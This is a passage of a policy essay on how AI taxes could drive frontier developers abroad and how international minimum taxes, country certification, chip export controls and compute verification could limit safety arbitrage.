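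Suppose an extra $10 billion of compute would raise a developer's chance of building the dominant model by 8 percentage points, and the winner would earn $200 billion. The extra chance is worth $16 billion on average, so the developer buys the compute. If the government took half the winnings without any deduction for the spending, the extra chance would be worth only $8 billion, and the developer wouldn't buy it. With a 10 per cent tax, the extra chance would be worth $14.4 billion, and the developer would still buy the compute.

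If the 50 per cent tax refunded half of the developer's spending, win or lose, the developer would pay $5 billion for a chance worth $8 billion and would still race. To slow the race, a government would therefore have to limit training directly or tax without a refund, which most economists would consider bad design.

Slowing American developers would also reduce their lead over Chinese ones. If a tax slowed American progress by 10 per cent, developers there would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. A three-month lead would disappear in about two and a half years if Chinese developers kept their pace, or in about five years if they slowed by 5 per cent.

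If American developers slowed down, foreign rivals might well slow down too. According to the House report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. The more these developers depend on copying, the less they would gain from a slowdown in American models. Carbon researchers have found a similar effect, in which cleaner technology spreads from regulated factories to unregulated ones and emissions fall in both. China's chip shortage would also make it hard for Chinese developers to carry out larger training runs, even if they gained customers.

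Extra time helps only if developers or governments use it. A developer with less money might cut safety research before it cut training, and one with a shrinking lead might shorten its tests. But OpenAI and Google probably put the most competitive pressure on Anthropic today, and they would pay the same tax. Slowing all three could ease that pressure without changing which of them was ahead.

A tax of a few per cent on receipts would probably neither let Chinese developers such as Moonshot take over the market nor allow much more time for safety work. A 50 per cent equity levy could slow American developers substantially, and its effect on safety would then depend heavily on whether Chinese developers also slowed down.

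## Could countries agree on a minimum that removes the reason to move?

A developer has little reason to move to a country that would tax and regulate it as heavily as its home country does. But a country can often attract business by being slightly more lenient than its neighbours, and those neighbours can respond by becoming more lenient too.

### Why countries undercut each other

Suppose countries A and B each host a frontier developer that brings in $10 billion a year in taxes and wages. If only one country relaxes its safety rules, it draws $5 billion of that income away from the other. But every lax country also causes $3 billion a year of expected harm in each country, because an escaped AI agent or a cyberattack can easily cross a border. The table shows what each country ends up with, in billions of dollars, first without a penalty and then with a trade restriction that a strict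 country imposes on a lax one, which costs the lax country $3 billion.

| Safety rules | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| A lax, B strict | A 12, B 2 | A 9, B 2 |
| A strict, B lax | A 2, B 12 | A 2, B 9 |
| Both lax | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 4 |

Without a penalty, A gains $2 billion by being lax whatever B does (12 instead of 10 if B is strict, or 4 instead of 2 if B is lax). The same is true of B, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each ends up with $4 billion when each could have had $10 billion if both were strict.

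With the penalty, A does better by staying strict as long as B is strict. But if B is lax, nobody penalises A, and A still does better by being lax. An agreement could therefore last once both countries had joined, but neither would want to join first.

The penalty also has to exceed what a government believes it would gain from undercutting. A government that thought its lax rules would do no harm at home would expect to gain $5 billion, so a $3 billion penalty wouldn't stop it.

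Alternatively, countries can take away the gain from undercutting. They have tried this with corporate tax.

### How the global minimum tax works

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with revenue above €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, ran the negotiations. If a group pays less than 15 per cent on its profit in some country, another government may collect the difference, which is called a top-up tax. Saint-Amans, in *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?*, gives the order in which governments can claim it:

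1. The low-tax country can collect the top-up itself.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

Suppose a French AI company books €1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, or €50 million. The company has a payroll of €200 million and €2 billion of equipment there. The rules exempt some profit to allow for real activity in the country, and from 2033 the exempt amount will be 5 per cent of payroll and equipment, or €110 million in this case. The top-up tax is 10 per cent of the other €890 million, or €89 million, so the company pays €139 million in total.

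If the low-tax country doesn't collect the €89 million, France will. The company pays the same either way, so the low-tax country would only be giving money to France. The low-tax country can keep its 5 per cent rate for smaller companies and still collect the top-up from large ones.

The exemption makes the minimum tax much weaker for data centres. If the company had €20 billion of equipment in the low-tax country and made €2 billion of profit there, half of the profit would be exempt and the total tax would be €200 million, or 10 per cent of the profit. The minimum tax therefore does more to stop a developer from booking its profits elsewhere than from moving its chips, and the location of the chips matters more for safety.

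### Who adopted it, and what happened

Far fewer countries have passed the rules than agreed to them. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) found information on 218 tax systems for *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*. By 2026, 62 had the domestic top-up, 47 had the rule for parent companies and 33 had the backstop that lets other countries collect. The other 155, including the United States, China and India, had none of the three.

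The domestic top-up tax has spread furthest, as we would expect if governments wanted to keep the money. Fourteen of 22 tax havens, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have adopted it.

Koch and colleagues also found that when the share of a country's ten main foreign investors with the parent-company rule was 10 percentage points higher, the country was 7.7 points more likely to have a domestic top-up. This is only a correlation, but it fits the French example, in which a low-tax country has a reason to adopt a top-up because France will otherwise collect the money.

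Tax havens feared that companies would leave if their taxes rose. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report in which Guernsey's treasury chief said that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were moving out because of the increase. This is encouraging, though it comes from a politician defending the tax. Companies also had fewer places to go once many other havens had introduced the same top-up tax.

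There is less evidence on profit shifting. The OECD (2026) predicts from a model that the tax will reduce it by 22.6 to 44.6 per cent. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025) estimates that top-ups account for €53 million, or 45 per cent, of the expected extra revenue in Slovakia. The rest comes from ordinary corporate tax, presumably because companies would shift less profit out of the country. Some shifting would continue, since a company in a country with a 25 per cent tax rate can still save 10 percentage points by booking profit where the rate is 15 per cent. *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a model of the world economy.

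*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD paper and the first study of what companies did, compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. In 2024, the first year of the tax, the larger groups' effective tax rates rose relative to the smaller groups', but their investment and employment didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Thomas, reporting on the study for Reuters, puts the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion.

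Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, notes that this is about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. The effective rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, and Michel calculates from other research that investment could eventually fall by about 8 per cent. One year is too short to rule that out, since companies had planned most of their 2024 investment before the tax began.

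The study is also weak evidence about relocation. It uses figures for whole corporate groups, so a company that cancelled a factory in Ireland and built the same one in Texas would show no change in investment. And a group with €800 million of revenue has less to gain from complicated tax planning than Google does.

### The American exemption

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax, known as section 899, on income earned in America by residents of countries that used the backstop against American companies. Saint-Amans reports that the threat was suspended only when France and Germany gave in that June.

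The resulting deal, which 147 countries and territories approved on January 5, 2026, exempts groups with an American parent from both the parent-company rule and the backstop (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). In their place, the other countries accept America's own minimum tax on foreign profit. Its 14 per cent rate is close to the Pillar Two rate, but it applies to a company's average across all foreign countries.

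An average rate can hide low taxes in individual countries. If an American developer made $1 billion in a country with a 5 per cent tax and another $1 billion in a country with a 25 per cent tax, its average rate would be 15 per cent and it would owe no American top-up. Under the original rules, it could have owed up to $100 million on the profit in the first country. That country can still collect the money with a domestic top-up, because the deal exempts American groups only from the other two rules.

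The deal therefore works best where low-tax countries want the revenue. Zorka Milin, a tax campaigner quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, says the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. The countries in the deal will review it by 2029, according to Skadden's *OECD Publishes Pillar Two* (2026).

The exemption also gives American developers a reason not to leave. A developer that restructured under an Irish parent company would lose the exemption, because its parent would no longer be American. The European countries that gave way to Trump may have made such inversions slightly less attractive.

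The January deal also lets governments give larger tax breaks for real activity. Companies can receive tax breaks worth up to 5.5 per cent of their payroll or of the yearly fall in their equipment's value without triggering a top-up. If the €20 billion data centre lost a fifth of its value each year, the limit would be €220 million. With a profit of €2 billion and a 15 per cent tax rate, its owner would owe €300 million before the tax break and €80 million after it, or 4 per cent of profit. Under the old rules, an ordinary tax credit of that size would have triggered a top-up of €110 million.

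Koch and colleagues expect countries to compete more through such incentives and less through low headline rates. This leaves a large gap in the minimum for frontier developers, because their chips are expensive and lose value quickly. A country that wanted to attract a frontier data centre could still charge it very little tax.

### What a safety agreement could copy

The tax agreement survived the loss of its largest member because a low-tax country could gain revenue by following it, and other countries could often collect the money if that country refused. A minimum safety standard could use the same three levels, but they would work less well.

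| Who acts | For tax | For safety | What the safety version would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host country | Collects the top-up | Inspects developers and enforces the standard | Inspection costs money instead of raising it |
| The parent company's country | Collects what the host leaves | Applies its own safety rules to its companies' work abroad | Its inspectors need the host's permission to enter |
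| Other countries | Collect what both leave | Refuse to let unsafe models be sold | Models that a company uses only internally or gives away |

France can fully replace €89 million that another government fails to collect. It can partly replace a missing safety test, for instance by testing a model before it goes on sale in France. But duties that depend on where the work happens, such as security and whistleblower protection, still need a host country willing to enforce them.

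A safety agreement therefore has to give hosts another reason to join. Chips and access to customers are the obvious candidates.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Member countries agree on minimum standards for developing and using advanced AI.
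2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses and inspects developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has the right laws and can enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries.

The last two steps could themselves be conditions for certification, so that countries would be penalised for failing to penalise others. If the UAE failed its assessment, Japan would have to stop sending it chips or risk losing its own certificate. This matters because, in the table at the start, a strict country could choose whether to impose the penalty, and governments often prefer to let someone else bear the cost.

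Trager and colleagues expect trade measures to work for two reasons. They cite a review of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims, and they cite the example of aviation. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country doesn't meet international safety standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards. So rival powers can share a minimum safety standard when unsafe planes threaten both.

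Certifying countries also helps to protect commercial secrets. A developer would show its weights and code to its own national regulator, and international officials would examine the regulator. Governments worry about leaks through international bodies because some states are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The strict version's biggest weakness is that it depends on its largest members. If the United States joined and then left, other members would have to choose between cutting off trade in American AI and breaking the agreement. Most would probably break it. Trager and colleagues accept that if one important member left, a series of others could follow.

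The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into its defence ministry, where the standards wouldn't apply. And the proposal assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license their own developers, which the United States hasn't done.

Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft because a customs officer can't see which model wrote the software in a washing machine. Border adjustment for taxes has the same problem. Restricting chip exports is a more practical penalty because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers.

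### Ships and banks

Shipping had an extreme version of the relocation problem. A ship's legal home is the country whose flag it flies, and an owner can change the flag by filling in some forms. Many owners registered their ships in countries with low taxes and weak safety enforcement.

Since 1982, maritime authorities, most of them European, have inspected foreign ships in their ports under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The authorities also rank flags by how often their ships are detained. Ships with badly ranked flags face more inspections, and the authorities can ban repeat offenders from their ports.

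Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) studied 4,080 inspections by Swedish officials and found 63 per cent fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. The ranking also gives registries a reason to turn bad ships away. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both register a great many foreign-owned ships, have spent years on the group's list of good flags. They still compete on tax and convenience, but they have less freedom to compete by being lax on safety.

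Some owners respond by changing flags again. In a later study, Cariou and Wolff found that ships with more faults were more likely to change flags. Inspectors also can't reach a ship that never visits their ports. Many old tankers now carry Russian oil to Asia under obscure flags, often with doubtful insurance. A developer that used its models only internally would be similarly hard to reach.

Financial blacklists put pressure on the country itself. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, keeps a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a blacklist of the worst cases. Banks usually check transfers from listed countries more carefully, and some stop doing business there.

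Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that going on the grey list reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Some of this effect may be due to other problems in listed countries that deter investors. But governments clearly want to get off the list. The UAE was listed in March 2022, tightened its enforcement and was removed in February 2024. This is a useful precedent because the UAE is one of the most likely places for a developer to go.

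The task force also found that countries improve their laws more easily than their enforcement. It counted satisfactory laws in 36 per cent of countries in 2012 and 76 per cent in 2022, but results in practice were much weaker. A government could pass a frontier safety law in a few months to get its chips, then give the regulator too few staff to enforce it. Trager and colleagues therefore want an assessment to cover enforcement as well as laws.

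Blacklists also don't treat all countries equally. In 2016 the task force criticised the United States for making it easy to hide who owns a company, but it has never put the country on either list. An AI organisation would probably find it just as hard to refuse certification to the country that designs most of the chips its members use.

### Enforcing a standard through chips

South Korea and the Netherlands share power over the supply of advanced chips with the United States and Taiwan. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If these four governments agreed to supply only certified countries, a host country that failed certification would have almost nowhere else to buy. The four governments would need a rule against undercutting each other, like the rules in the existing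 groups that control exports of missile and chemical technology.

The penalty would take effect quickly because AI compute is growing fast. At the recent rate, a country with 5 per cent of the world's AI compute would have about 2 per cent one year after losing its supply of new chips, and less than 1 per cent after two years. Developers who need new chips to compete would have a strong reason to leave, or to press the government to follow the standard.

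But the country would still have the chips it had already bought. Five per cent of the world's total is about 850,000 H100 equivalents, enough for a developer to do a lot of dangerous work. Governments would need to assess a country before it received that many chips.

Checking compliance has become easier in one respect, because the largest data centres are too big to hide from satellites. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry that gives each AI chip an identity number and records its owner. It would show inspectors where the chips ought to be and might reveal smuggling.

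Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against them. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

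This works only if the snapshots are hard to fake and the chips are registered, and smuggled chips would not be. Inspectors would also find it easier to check how much computing a run used than how good its safety tests were. A realistic first standard might therefore cover chip records, protection of weights and incident reports, and leave the choice of tests to national regulators.

### If the United States or China stayed out

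To stop safety arbitrage, an agreement only has to cover the places where a departing developer could realistically go. An American developer is unlikely to move to China to escape an American tax, so an agreement among the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states would cover nearly all the plausible destinations even if China refused to join.

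China's absence from the agreement would matter much more for lost market share than for relocation. Its developers could keep gaining customers while following weaker rules, and members couldn't easily block models that anyone can download. The United States would be more reluctant to join, for fear of helping Chinese rivals. But members could still limit the chips China receives, as some already do, and a modest standard would put little burden on their own developers.

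If the United States stayed out, the agreement would lose its main enforcer. Members could still apply their rules to models that American developers sold to them. But Washington might retaliate, as it threatened to do over the minimum tax. France and Germany gave in to that threat even though the tax mattered to them, so they might also give in over a safety standard.

If the United States stayed out of the agreement, a developer that left for a member country would move to stricter rules, so the tax that drove it out would have made the developer safer. The danger would come from non-members that competed for American developers by promising lax rules, especially if the US government was willing to sell those countries chips.

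The tax agreement got further in Europe, where EU law required most members to adopt it, than elsewhere. Lancieri thinks that if countries harmonise their AI rules, they may likewise do so in groups with similar interests.

### What companies and governments have promised

International commitments on frontier AI are mostly voluntary. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati company G42, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The commitments therefore covered developers in some of the countries that most worry American officials. But several companies missed the February 2025 deadline, and no government penalised them.

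The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't set specific duties for training or securing a frontier model.

In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Outside audits would go further than California's law, but the companies must hire the auditors before they know the standards.

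The accord would do little to stop a developer from moving to a country with lax rules. The companies made the promises, so the UAE or Malaysia would have no duty to enforce them if one of the companies moved there. A new developer that hadn't signed wouldn't be bound. And because the commitments are voluntary, the companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as countries do, and one could drop a commitment that became expensive, especially if a rival had done so first.

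The accord could still help countries prepare for a shared minimum. If American auditors worked out how to check a developer's internal controls, other countries could copy their methods. Port inspectors similarly enforce standards that governments and shipping experts have already agreed on.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on November 30. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. Better models have lower perplexity.

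A single number would make an agreement easier to negotiate, as the 15 per cent rate did for tax. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could stop improving a model's text prediction just before it reached the limit, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make it much better at hacking.

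The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI and Anthropic could check each other's published scores, but not each other's private models. A promise between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless Congress or the courts allowed it. A limit agreed between two American companies wouldn't bind Moonshot in Beijing, or former employees who started a company in London.

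Even so, the leaders of one of the largest developers have asked for limits. Governments usually find it easier to impose a minimum on an industry when its biggest companies want their rivals to follow the same rules.

### A global AI tax

A higher minimum tax could remove much more of the financial reason to leave. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the global minimum for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 per cent. Under the break-even rule, this would greatly reduce the loss of value that a developer would accept in order to move:

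| Lowest tax rate abroad | Moving to avoid a 31% profit tax pays if it destroys less than | Moving to avoid a 50% equity levy plus a 21% profit tax pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% of the company's value | 60.5% |
| 15% | 19% | 54% |
| 25% | 8% | 47% |

A 25 per cent floor would give nearly any frontier developer little reason to leave over a profit tax. It would hardly change the decision under an equity levy, because the levy takes shares and the floor applies only to profit. Countries would need a separate agreement not to shelter companies from each other's equity levies, and no such agreement exists. The table assumes developers pay the full minimum. If countries kept the equipment exemption and the new tax breaks, a developer with large data centres abroad could pay much less.

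Windfall Trust also proposes giving more taxing rights to the countries where customers live. An earlier OECD plan would have let those countries tax a quarter of a large company's profit above 10 per cent of its revenue. If a developer had $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit, $30 billion of the profit would be above that threshold, and customers' countries could tax $7.5 billion of it. Windfall Trust suggests raising the share to as much as half, or $15 billion. Like a sales tax, a tax based on where customers live would give the company no reason to leave.

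Windfall Trust expects tax experts to be deeply sceptical of the plan, and they probably should be. The United States has blocked the earlier plan to tax profit where customers are, and it has won an exemption from much of the current minimum. It is unlikely to accept a 25 per cent minimum after rejecting one of 15 per cent. Windfall Trust replies that wars and pandemics have made politically impossible ideas acceptable before, and that AI might do the same.

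### Tax and safety together

Countries could combine the two kinds of minimum, for example by charging AI developers a minimum tax of 15 per cent on profit in certified countries and 25 per cent on profit in uncertified ones. A developer with $10 billion of annual profit in an uncertified country would pay up to $1 billion more a year, and other countries could collect the money if that country refused to.

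A developer could avoid this penalty by training its models in an uncertified country and booking the profit in Ireland. To prevent this, the penalty would have to depend on where the chips were. Members could tax the computing that a developer did in uncertified countries, or stop selling chips to those countries.

Tax revenue could help pay for enforcement, though. If a developer made $50 billion in annual profit, an extra 2 per cent tax on it would raise $1 billion, roughly twice the IAEA's regular budget. Members could offer to share the money with countries that inspected developers properly. A host country would then gain revenue by enforcing the safety standard, as it now does by adopting the domestic top-up. The chip registry that Irwin and colleagues suggested to help collect a token tax could also help enforce the safety standard.

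A minimum tax rate would limit how much a developer could save by moving, but minimum safety rules would remove little of the financial reason to move unless the rules caused long delays. On $50 billion of profit, the difference between a 31 and a 15 per cent tax is $8 billion a year, or 40 times the $200 million that a developer might spend on complying with safety rules. Minimum safety rules would still make a move much less dangerous, because a developer that went to Abu Dhabi for lower taxes would have to guard its weights and report its accidents there too.

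This is a good reason to keep the tax and safety negotiations separate, even if they share some tools. Governments have fought over corporate tax for decades, and the United States would probably reject a safety agreement that included a tax it had already refused. A safety standard could start with the countries that supply advanced chips and the few that want to host the largest data centres, and none of them would have to change their tax rates.
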